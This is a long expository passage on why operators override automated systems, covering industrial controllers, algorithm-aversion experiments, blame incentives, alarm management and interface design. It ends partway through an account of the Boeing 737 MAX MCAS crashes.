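A refinery, chemical works or paper mill typically has between 500 and 5,000 controllers, nearly all of which use the same PID formula as the blood-pressure pump. In automatic mode, each controller moves a valve to hold one flow, level, pressure or temperature at a target. An operator can switch the controller to manual mode and set the valve instead.

Desborough and Miller (2002), in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, graded 26,000 of these controllers for Honeywell, which makes control systems. They found 36% in "open loop", meaning the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit more than 30% of the time. Another 32% were running but rated fair or poor, generally because they were sluggish or kept oscillating. The remaining 32% were acceptable or better. Some of the open loops were harmless, such as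 a bypass the plant uses only during start-up, but many of the controllers in manual were obsolete or had a problem that prevented automatic operation.

The results were better in a later survey of 116 plants, *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020), where 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and 20% needed retuning. The improvement is probably smaller than the two surveys suggest. Nash counted controllers that were outside their normal mode more than half the time, while the earlier survey's threshold was 30%. Nash's count also leaves out controllers whose normal mode is manual, as it may be for a start-up bypass. The plants were customers of Nash's company, which sells software for finding bad controllers.

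Oscillation is a strong reason to switch a controller off. Suppose the level in a tank is 1 cm too high. Every minute the controller adds or drains enough liquid to cancel the whole deviation, but it works from a reading that is a minute old. The deviations from one minute to the next are

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

The level reaches the target after two minutes, but the controller is still responding to the old reading and drains another centimetre, so the level keeps cycling around the target. If the controller corrected only a quarter of each deviation, the level would be within 0.2 cm of the target after five minutes. An operator who can't change that setting can steady the level by switching to manual and draining 1 cm once.

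A sticking valve also causes oscillation. The controller keeps increasing its signal until the valve jumps too far, and then has to reverse. A troubleshooting guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) gives a quick test, which is to put the controller in manual and hold the valve still. If the reading settles, the valve may be sticking. Operators who switch to manual to calm an oscillation are running the same test, so they have seen that it helps. But in manual, only the operator responds to the next disturbance, and one switch can lead to a whole shift of adjustments.

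Frequent intervention is therefore a useful sign of a fault. AIChE's guide tells engineers to start looking for faults in the controllers that are always in manual, because operators quickly lose patience with ones that don't work well. Suppose a fifth of a plant's controllers are faulty, and operators put 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones in manual. Three quarters of the controllers in manual would then be faulty.

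The fault may lie outside the controller. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around leaky valves, which made the valves stick. Weeks later the operators complained that control was sluggish, and a technician loosened the packing again.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Some operators reject automation that works well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with almost 2,400 people in total. In three, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

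Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. In four of the experiments, that person was the participant. Before choosing, some had seen the model's results, some the person's, some both and some neither. The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about the airline passengers.

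Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had watched the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues compared only these people with those who had not seen the model perform, the effect was still clear in three experiments but could have been chance in the fourth.

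People were harder on the model's mistakes than on their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People also expected far too much of the model. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right.

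Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave everyone the same advice and varied only whether it was said to come from an algorithm or from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were told 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The true weight was 164. Logg and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as

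(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when they predicted the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%).

The two sets of results are compatible because nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also liked the model at least as much as the person. How much people prefer an algorithm depends partly on whose judgement it would replace. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves.

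Operators see automation's mistakes, and their alternative is their own judgement. Both conditions make people less willing to rely on automation. Expertise may reduce that willingness further. Logg and colleagues found that 70 national security professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind than members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate when the advice came from an algorithm. However, these were short experiments on forecasting, and an operator who has watched a controller work for years has seen many more successes than the participants did.

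Aversion also depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the setting and the research method. Another review of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Controlling a valve doesn't seem to call for personal treatment, so an operator's opinion of the controller's ability should matter most.

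Counting rejected advice is a poor way to measure aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every failure to follow correct algorithmic advice and reports rates of 45.1% for the general public and 44.4% for a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. But a person may reject correct advice just because they think it is wrong. To show aversion, researchers need a comparison, such as how people respond to the same advice from a person, or to the same model before and after they see it err.

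### A preference for acting

Some people may intervene because acting feels better than waiting. The best-known evidence comes from football. A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a direction at about the same time as the kicker. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) studied 286 penalties from top leagues and championships.

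| Goalkeeper's choice | Number of kicks | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jumped left | 141 | 14.2% |
| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 33.3% |
| Jumped right | 127 | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers jumped 94% of the time, although they saved far more kicks when they stayed. Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which holds that a bad outcome feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Jumping is normal for a goalkeeper, so letting in a goal feels worse after standing still. Of the 32 professional goalkeepers they surveyed in Israel, 17 said they would feel equally bad whatever they had done. Of the other 15, 11 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre, which fits the theory but could be chance.

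*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that the goalkeepers were not biased. Kickers respond to what goalkeepers do, so a goalkeeper who stayed in the centre more often would soon face more kicks to the sides. The paper analyses several data sets, including 1,043 German penalties, as a game in which the kicker and goalkeeper each try to anticipate the other, and finds that goalkeepers play close to the best strategy. Bar-Eli and colleagues had already accepted that staying was best only if kickers did not change their behaviour.

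The 33.3% save rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 kicks, 6 of which were saved. Goalkeepers may have stayed when they could tell where the ball was going, since 10 of those 18 kicks (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. If goalkeepers who stayed had faced the usual mix of kicks, the same save rates for each direction would give about 17%, compared with 11–12% for jumping. This much smaller advantage depends on the outcomes of the ten centre kicks.

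The critics' main objection doesn't apply to most operators, because a chemical reactor is not an opponent that adapts to their choices. But this difference also makes the study only an analogy for what happens in a control room. Frequent tampering by operators would be more direct evidence, though they may also tamper because they mistake noise for a fault.

### Blame

An intervention that makes results worse can still be a sensible choice for the person who makes it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies this in Kentucky, where judges decide after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high, and judges could hear this rating. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants rated low or moderate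 risk, which judges could override by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

If the recommendation worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have changed little, because the algorithm and its ratings stayed the same. Albright's alternative is that it changed the cost of a mistake. Let P be the chance that a defendant released without money bail commits misconduct, and B the blame that the judge then receives. Let q be the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and D the cost that the judge attaches to this. The judge requires money if

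P·B > q·D

Suppose q·D is 1 and B is 10, so the judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a lenient recommendation lets the judge share the blame and B falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

Albright studied about 131,000 decisions from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Part of this increase may have come from the rating itself, because the law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimates they had used it in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

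These results fit the blame explanation but don't measure blame. Judges may also have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy. But they still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

The same reasoning applies to other operators. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, M the blame for leaving a wrong decision alone, and A the blame for a needless intervention. An operator who wants to avoid blame intervenes when

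p > A/(A + M)

If people blame an operator nine times as much for missing a failure as for intervening needlessly, the operator will step in once they think there is a 10% chance that the system is wrong. If both mistakes do equal harm, the organisation would want the operator to wait until the system was more likely wrong than right.

People tend to blame inaction more when its results are easier to see. The public often hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but it is rarely possible to prove that a detention or a halt was needless. People also blame inaction more when they expect action, as they often do after something has gone wrong. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that a central bank may feel pressure to "do something" in a weak economy, even if the risks of a change outweigh its benefits. Blame could also explain why some bail judges detained more people after someone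 else on release committed a shocking crime. Albright points out that public scrutiny may have given these judges more to lose by being lenient, in which case they had not necessarily misjudged the risk.

A rule against intervening can instead shift blame onto operators who intervene. An operator who leaves a safety system running as instructed can cite the instruction if things go badly, while one who overrides the system has to defend the decision alone. The 1979 rule for reactor operators therefore probably changed their incentives as well as their knowledge.

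### Not seeing what the system is doing

Operators may also take over because they can't tell what the automation is doing or what it will do next. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case. A night-shift operator changes a controller's setting to suit maximum production and doesn't tell the next shift. The day-shift operator, who is trying to save energy, gets repeated alarms from the controller, puts it in manual, and has to keep adjusting it for the rest of the shift. The controller was working as the night operator had set it, but the day operator had no way of knowing that.

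Alarms can add to the confusion. They are so easy to set up that plants have too many, and in a real incident so many go off at once that the operator can't find the cause.

Even a controller working as designed can look broken. In some versions of the PID formula, the first term responds to the reading instead of the gap between the reading and the target. Such a controller doesn't react sharply when the operator changes the target, and according to AIChE's guide, some operators stay in manual because of this slow response. Others keep changing the target to hurry a controller that is already correcting the problem.

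Confusing guidance also seems to have led pilots to disconnect the autopilot in the collision-avoidance experiment that Pritchett described. But neither that experiment nor the plant examples isolate the effect of being unable to see what the automation is doing, because the automation may also have been wrong or badly set up. More information might not always help. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that transparency could make people more comfortable with an algorithm or make it obvious that the algorithm will err.

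### Reading a log of interventions

Plant control systems usually record alarms, interventions and setting changes. An engineer can start by calculating each controller's service factor, the share of time it is in automatic control. AIChE's guide suggests using readings taken every minute for a week. It rates a service factor above 90% as good and one below 50% as poor, except for controllers that the plant needs only occasionally.

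The next step is to compare interventions across controllers and shifts. Suppose four shifts run the same ten controllers and intervene 80 times in a week. If 60 of the interventions are on one controller, and each shift made about 15 of them, that controller probably has a fault. If one shift made 60 interventions, spread across all ten controllers, the cause is more likely to be how that shift works or what it was asked to do. For example, a shift that had to change the production rate would have more reason to intervene.

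The timing of an intervention can help separate the remaining causes. The patterns below follow from the studies above, but none of those studies tested them as a set.

| Likely cause | Pattern in the log | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor automation | Every shift intervenes on the same controller | Look for oscillation, a sticking valve or a bad sensor |
| Algorithm aversion | Interventions rise after a visible error and stay high after the repair | Compare the operator's results with the system's |
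| Preference for acting | Many small adjustments while readings are within the control limits | Leave the process alone for a trial period |
| Blame | Interventions change after an incident elsewhere or a new rule, though the system has not changed | Ask what happens to people who make each kind of mistake |
| Poor visibility | Interventions follow alarm floods or unannounced changes, and operators soon reverse them | Ask operators what they thought the system was doing |

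A log can also miss interventions. Desborough and Miller report that operators had made up to about 30% of the more advanced controllers, which coordinate many valves at once, ineffective by setting their limits too tightly. These controllers were still switched on, so a count of switches to manual would not have included these interventions. Simpler controllers can also appear to be in automatic while a second controller, which should act on their output, is in manual.

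A log also does not record why anyone acted. An operator who adjusts something while every reading is in range may have smelled a leak. AIChE's guide recommends talking to operators from several shifts, because shifts may handle the same problem differently.

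## Designs that leave operators little reason to intervene

Once engineers know why operators keep intervening, they can often change the system to remove the reason. The right change depends on the reason, and most systems need several changes.

Suppose that 300 litres of liquid flow into a tank every minute, and a controller keeps the level steady by opening and closing the outlet valve. Each centimetre of depth holds 100 litres. For every centimetre that the level rises above its target, the controller lets out an extra 20 litres a minute. Six times in a 12-hour shift, another part of the plant empties a batch into the tank, which adds 200 litres a minute for ten minutes. If h is the height above the target in centimetres, and t is the time in minutes since the batch began, then

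100 · dh/dt = 200 − 20h

h = 10 · (1 − e^(−t/5))

After three and a half minutes the level is 5 cm too high and an alarm goes off. When the batch ends, the level is 8.6 cm too high. The operators hear about each batch by radio, so they have learned to switch the controller to manual and open the outlet early. Sometimes they forget to switch it back.

### Building in what operators know

The operators have good reason to act early, because they know a batch is coming before the controller can detect it. Engineers can connect the controller to the signal that starts the batch, so that it lets out an extra 180 litres a minute as soon as the batch begins, without waiting for the level to rise. This is called feedforward control. The normal correction then has to handle only the remaining 20 litres a minute, and the level rises by 0.9 cm instead of 8.6 cm.

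Designing a system around people's working habits is harder than adding a valve signal to it. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing. Sometimes the packers had information that the algorithm lacked, and found a better solution. In other cases they couldn't follow the instructions exactly or didn't want to, for example if the items fitted into the box in only one arrangement.

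The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The shorter packing time is better evidence of a real gain than the drop in deviations, because an algorithm that tells people to do what they were going to do anyway will have fewer deviations even if nothing else improves. Packing was perhaps faster because fewer workers started with a box that was too small and then had to swap it. The new instructions may use more cardboard, however. Workers still changed the box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, so the instructions removed only some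 of their reasons for intervening.

An algorithm that learns from people's deviations can learn their mistakes too. If the bail court had trained its risk score on the weaker judges' overrides, the score would have started to count a missing telephone number heavily against defendants. Engineers therefore need to check that people's habits improve results before building them in. New signals also introduce new faults. If the batch signal comes on but no liquid arrives, the controller will drain the tank to nearly 8 cm below its target level, which it would never have done without the signal.

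### Allowing small changes

Some operators will want some control even when the controller works well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a small amount would satisfy people. They asked 288 participants to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

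When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People didn't use all the freedom they had, and even those with a limit of 2 changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

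Participants often made the model's forecasts worse. The errors in a third experiment suggest that the benefit came from people who would otherwise have ignored the model.

| Method the participant chose | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |

The gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants also picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

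Combining these errors with the choices people made in the first experiment gives a rough estimate of the gain. The average error is about 22.5 percentiles if 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, and about 19.5 if 76% use it with limited changes.

At the tank, engineers could add a dial that raises or lowers the outflow by up to 40 litres a minute while the controller keeps running. The dial would return to zero after half an hour. An operator who turned it the wrong way could move the level by only 2 cm, because the controller compensates. The same mistake in manual mode would move the level by 24 cm in an hour.

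A limit also blocks large corrections that are right. The participants knew nothing about the students that the model didn't, and they weren't professional forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may reduce accuracy when people have important information of their own, so the tank still needs its manual switch. The dial may not lower the intervention rate either, since it may replace a few overrides with many small adjustments. If the level is varying only by chance, each adjustment is tampering, though the limit keeps the damage small.

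### Showing what the system is doing

An operator who can't tell whether a system is waiting or stuck will eventually assume it is stuck. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied this with a display for people who monitor driverless vehicles from a control room. Their 24 participants each watched videos of simulated drives in four 15-minute sessions, with three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time. The vehicles occasionally stopped, for about 20 seconds on average, and participants had to pick out any that were stuck and assign them to a remote driver.

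For each vehicle, the screen showed the road ahead, a timer of how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". After 10 seconds, the border of the video normally turned amber. Participants had learned that this meant the vehicle had stopped, but probably not for long.

In each session, the researchers left out the amber border during one long stop. Participants intervened more often without the border, both during stops that called for no help (p = 0.002) and during stops that the researchers had designed to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004). The researchers had expected participants to overlook more vehicles that needed help when the border was missing. The border was meant to draw attention to a possible problem, but it had reassured people, even when a vehicle needed help.

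The experiment doesn't show how much the timer contributed, because it was on screen throughout. Participants had also come to expect the amber border, so they may have taken its absence for a fault. The stops without the border always came at the end of a vehicle's run, when participants may have been behaving differently for other reasons.

Longer stops drew many more interventions, with a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a stop and the chance that someone intervened. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. Participants couldn't see whether anyone was getting in or out. One said that a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without news. Some suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or sending further messages during the stop.

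The messages had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the message was a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it wasn't. This is good if the messages are right, but a vehicle that hasn't detected that it is stuck will display a reassuring message, and most operators will leave it there. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

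Showing operators a prediction is safer than reassuring them, because they can check a prediction. The tank's screen could show that a batch will run until 14:10 and that the level should peak 1 cm above target. If the level reaches 3 cm above target, the operator knows something is wrong, even if the controller has detected no fault.

### Showing results

People may also override a system because they judge it by the wrong measure. In 2010 the fashion retailer Zara introduced a program that recommended price cuts each week to the managers who set clearance prices in each country. A trial in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and the managers' pay rose with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the advice. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in that winter's sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries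 where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise did.

The managers seemed to be following their old rule of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The program was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean keeping a price high and leaving some stock unsold. In the median case it recommended no cut, while managers cut the price by 20%. The more weeks the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales, the more likely managers were to reject the recommendation. The program's screens may have encouraged this, because Zara had modelled them on its old reports and they displayed stock and sales most prominently.

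Zara changed the display twice. In summer 2011, it added a revenue score, calculated as the sale's revenue so far divided by the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no measurable effect on how often managers followed the advice. A year later, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Acceptance of the advice then rose by about 9.5 percentage points in the franchise countries relative to the countries where Zara owned the stores.

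A score of 43, for example, means little until the manager can see that last year's was 47. If the new display had only reminded managers that the program existed, the first change should have worked too. But Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had no randomised comparison. They compared franchise managers with the managers of Zara's own stores, even though both groups saw the same changes. The effect was largest, at 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the advice least, while acceptance fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that convergence would have happened by chance, because extreme results tend to move back towards the average.

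A manager also can't tell from last year's score whether overriding the program improved results. Finding out would take a randomised trial like the car-parts retailer's. After both changes, managers still rejected more than 30% of recommendations on average.

The comparison is easier for the tank because its batches are frequent and similar. The plant could show each shift how far the level strayed when operators handled a batch by hand and when they left it to the controller. The figures should also cover the hour after each batch, when the level can stray because operators forgot to switch back to automatic control. If operators take over only for unusually large batches, manual control will look worse than it is, so the shifts could alternate between the two methods for a few weeks.

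### Limiting alarms to those that need a response

Alarms are requests to intervene, and when a plant issues too many, its operators learn either to act needlessly or to ignore them. According to ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), an alarm under the international standard IEC 62682 indicates a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that a pump has stopped as planned is therefore not an alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

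The standards also limit how many alarms one operator should get. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the figures for large plants with a central control room.

| Measure, per operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | More than 20 |
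| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 20 |
| Alarms that flicker on and off | None | More than 5 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators had routinely ignored alarms that came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, according to *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.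 That is about 25 times the rate at which a flood starts.

Plants can meet the target for normal running, but many haven't. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants and found that about a third averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes. ABB reports that a gas-processing plant in Egypt cut its alarms from 400 to 8 in ten minutes, and its shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led that project and sells such work, and the plant may have made other improvements at the same time.

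The tank's 5 cm alarm goes off with every batch, 12 times a day, and operators don't need to do anything about it. Suppose the tank overflows at 30 cm above the target level. The worst likely fault is an outlet valve that jams shut during a batch, which raises the level by 5 cm a minute. If an operator needs four minutes to stop the flow, the alarm has to go off at 10 cm. If the operator needed much longer, the plant should have an automatic cut-off instead, for the same reason that reactors have a 30-minute rule. A noisy reading near 10 cm could still trigger the alarm repeatedly, so engineers would let it clear only when the level falls below, say, 9 cm.

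A plant can hit these targets and still have a bad alarm system. It can average one alarm every ten minutes even if a whole day's alarms arrive in the same hour, and the IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while the plant is stable. Staff can also reach the target by switching off alarms that matter, so the standard sets a target of zero unauthorised suppressions, according to ABB.

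### Making it cheap to wait

Operators often suspect a fault before they can be sure of one. Suppose an operator thinks there is a chance p that the system has gone wrong, and that a few more minutes will settle the question. Let W be the lasting damage that a real fault would do in those minutes, and N the cost of a needless intervention. Waiting is better if

p·W < (1 − p)·N

At p = 20%, the operator should wait if W is less than four times N. If engineers can bring W close to zero, the operator can wait even when a fault is likely, and will make fewer mistakes because waiting provides better evidence.

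Engineers can reduce W by slowing a process down, limiting how much it can change at once, or making its effects reversible. Software teams do the first two when they try a change on a few servers before the rest. Automatic checks on AI agents help if they stop actions that nobody can undo. At the tank, spreading each batch over 20 minutes instead of 10 would lower the peak from 8.6 cm to 4.9 cm, even without the batch signal. A pipe could also carry any overflow into a spare tank, where it would have to be pumped out but would not spill.

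It also matters whether an intervention can be reversed. Under Zara's rules, a price could not go up again during the sale, which lasted 10 to 12 weeks. A manager who left a price too high for a week could cut it the next week, but one who cut it too soon could not undo the cut. Waiting too long usually cost less than cutting too soon, yet managers commonly cut prices that the program would have left alone. They also tended to bring different groups of products to the same price, which left them fewer prices to set. Once two groups shared a price, the rules kept their prices the same until the end of the sale. Zara had legal and practical reasons for these rules, but a screen could at least mark the choices that a manager can't reverse.

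The drawback of small errors is that nobody feels any urgency about them. A price that is 2% too low does no visible harm in one shop but may lose a lot of money across a thousand. If each error is too small to justify intervening, somebody has to keep track of the total. Operators also need to know that their method of recovering from an error works. A spare tank that is already full offers no protection, and an operator who relies on it will wait too long to intervene.

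### Reports that lead to repairs

An operator who switches a faulty controller to manual solves the problem for one shift. Reporting the fault is a better option if it leads to a repair, but switching to manual is the only thing that works when nobody acts on reports.

There is little direct evidence that a reporting route reduces interventions. The managers of Zara's own stores gave feedback that helped improve the program's display, and they followed the program's advice more often than franchise managers did. But the managers of Zara's own stores had to use the program, while franchises could ignore it. They also set prices together at headquarters, where colleagues could influence them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies, including one of hydropower, in which people deviated from an algorithm's recommendations because it had left out some of their costs or incentives.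 In each case, finding out why they deviated led to a better algorithm.

Alarm reviews follow a more established procedure. The IChemE Safety Centre advises engineers to ask operators about their alarms and, in many cases, to start with the few "bad actors", the alarms that most often go off for no good reason. Before changing any settings, the engineers can use the past month's records to work out which alarms would have gone off under the proposed ones. The plant then formally approves the changes and monitors whether the alarm rate falls.

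The tank's operators could choose a reason from a short list whenever they switch to manual. Suppose they switch 100 times in a month and choose "batch coming" 70 times, "valve sticking" 20 times and something else 10 times. The engineers would connect the batch signal first and then repair the valve. A few weeks later, the records might show that operators still take over for batches from one unit, because the engineers forgot to connect its signal.

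The plant also has to tell every shift what it has repaired. Otherwise, operators who learned two years ago that the controller couldn't handle a batch will keep switching to manual out of habit. A note beside the controls, with the date of the repair and a chart of the next ten batches, would give them a reason to try the controller again. The list of reasons that operators choose from when they switch to manual has to stay short, or they will pick the top item without reading it, as people do with permission prompts. They will also leave out their real reason if they expect to be blamed for it.

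### Removing a reason, hiding it, or making intervention difficult

All these designs can lower the intervention rate, but so can much worse ones. In the original tank, before connecting the batch signal, engineers could have simply moved the alarm from 5 cm to 10 cm. The level would still have swung by 8.6 cm with every batch, but the alarm would have stayed silent, hiding the reason to intervene, and some operators would have stopped intervening. With the batch signal connected, the same change is harmless because the level no longer swings.

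A plant can also leave the reason in plain view and make it hard to act on, such as by requiring a form and a supervisor's signature before anyone switches to manual. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse what happens when a person pays an extra price for a mistake made against an algorithm's recommendation. Let N again be the cost of a needless intervention, M the cost of missing a fault, and Δ the extra price, such as an audit or a reprimand. If the system recommends carrying on, the person intervenes only when the chance of a fault is above

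(N + Δ)/(N + M + Δ)

Suppose a needless intervention costs the plant 1 (N) and a missed fault costs it 9 (M). Without the extra price, the operator intervenes when the chance of a fault is above 10%, which is best for the plant. If the extra price on a needless intervention (Δ) is 8, the threshold rises to 50%. An operator whose private information puts the chance of a fault at 30% then has an incentive to ignore it and leave the system running. That costs the plant 2.7 on average, whereas intervening would cost 0.7.

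McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation in uncertain cases, so that people can use what they know. Some obstacles are still worth having, such as a second signature before an irreversible action. Zalando's filter, which blocks some of managers' price cuts, doesn't remove the managers' reasons for making them, but it targets the cuts most likely to lose money.

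The intervention rate falls in all of these cases, so other measurements are needed to tell them apart. The table shows the pattern to expect at the tank in each case.

| Measurement | Reason removed | Reason hidden | Intervention made difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to manual | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Swings in level when nobody intervenes | Smaller | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Test faults that operators notice | Unchanged | Fewer | Unchanged |
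| Test faults that they act on in time | Unchanged | Fewer | Fewer |
| Workarounds, such as changing the target to force the valve open | Fewer | Unchanged or fewer | More |
| Switches after the plant restores the old alarm or drops the form | Stay low | Rise | Rise |

Engineers can use the swings in level to judge whether the automation itself has improved. They can use test faults, staged in a simulator or announced as a drill, to check whether operators would still catch a real fault. A good design makes operators less likely to override the automation's right decisions but no less likely to override its wrong ones. By that standard, the amber border in Bogg and Birrell's experiment only partly succeeded, because it made people less likely to intervene in both kinds of stop.

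If operators acted on 90% of test faults before a change and act on 70% after it, ten tests before and ten after will probably not reveal the difference. A plant would need about 60 tests before and 60 after to have a good chance of detecting it. Running that many tests takes time, whereas the number of switches to manual is available every morning.

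## When a person should step in, and how to keep that possible

Even a well-designed system can fail in a way that only a person can correct. The strongest evidence that people should stay able to step in comes from official accounts of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 and the Amazon cloud outage in 2025.

### Automation that kept pushing the nose down

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to pitch its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

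Pilots could stop or reverse each stabiliser movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. The override was therefore temporary, like a manual fix to a server that a control program keeps resetting.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the automation then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

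A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After countering several movements, they noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

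After the crash, the US regulator told pilots how to recognise the fault and told them to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same problem and apparently used the switches. But the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the plane crashed, the motor seems to have been reconnected. The crew briefly trimmed the nose up, MCAS pushed it down five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

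In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond at once. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

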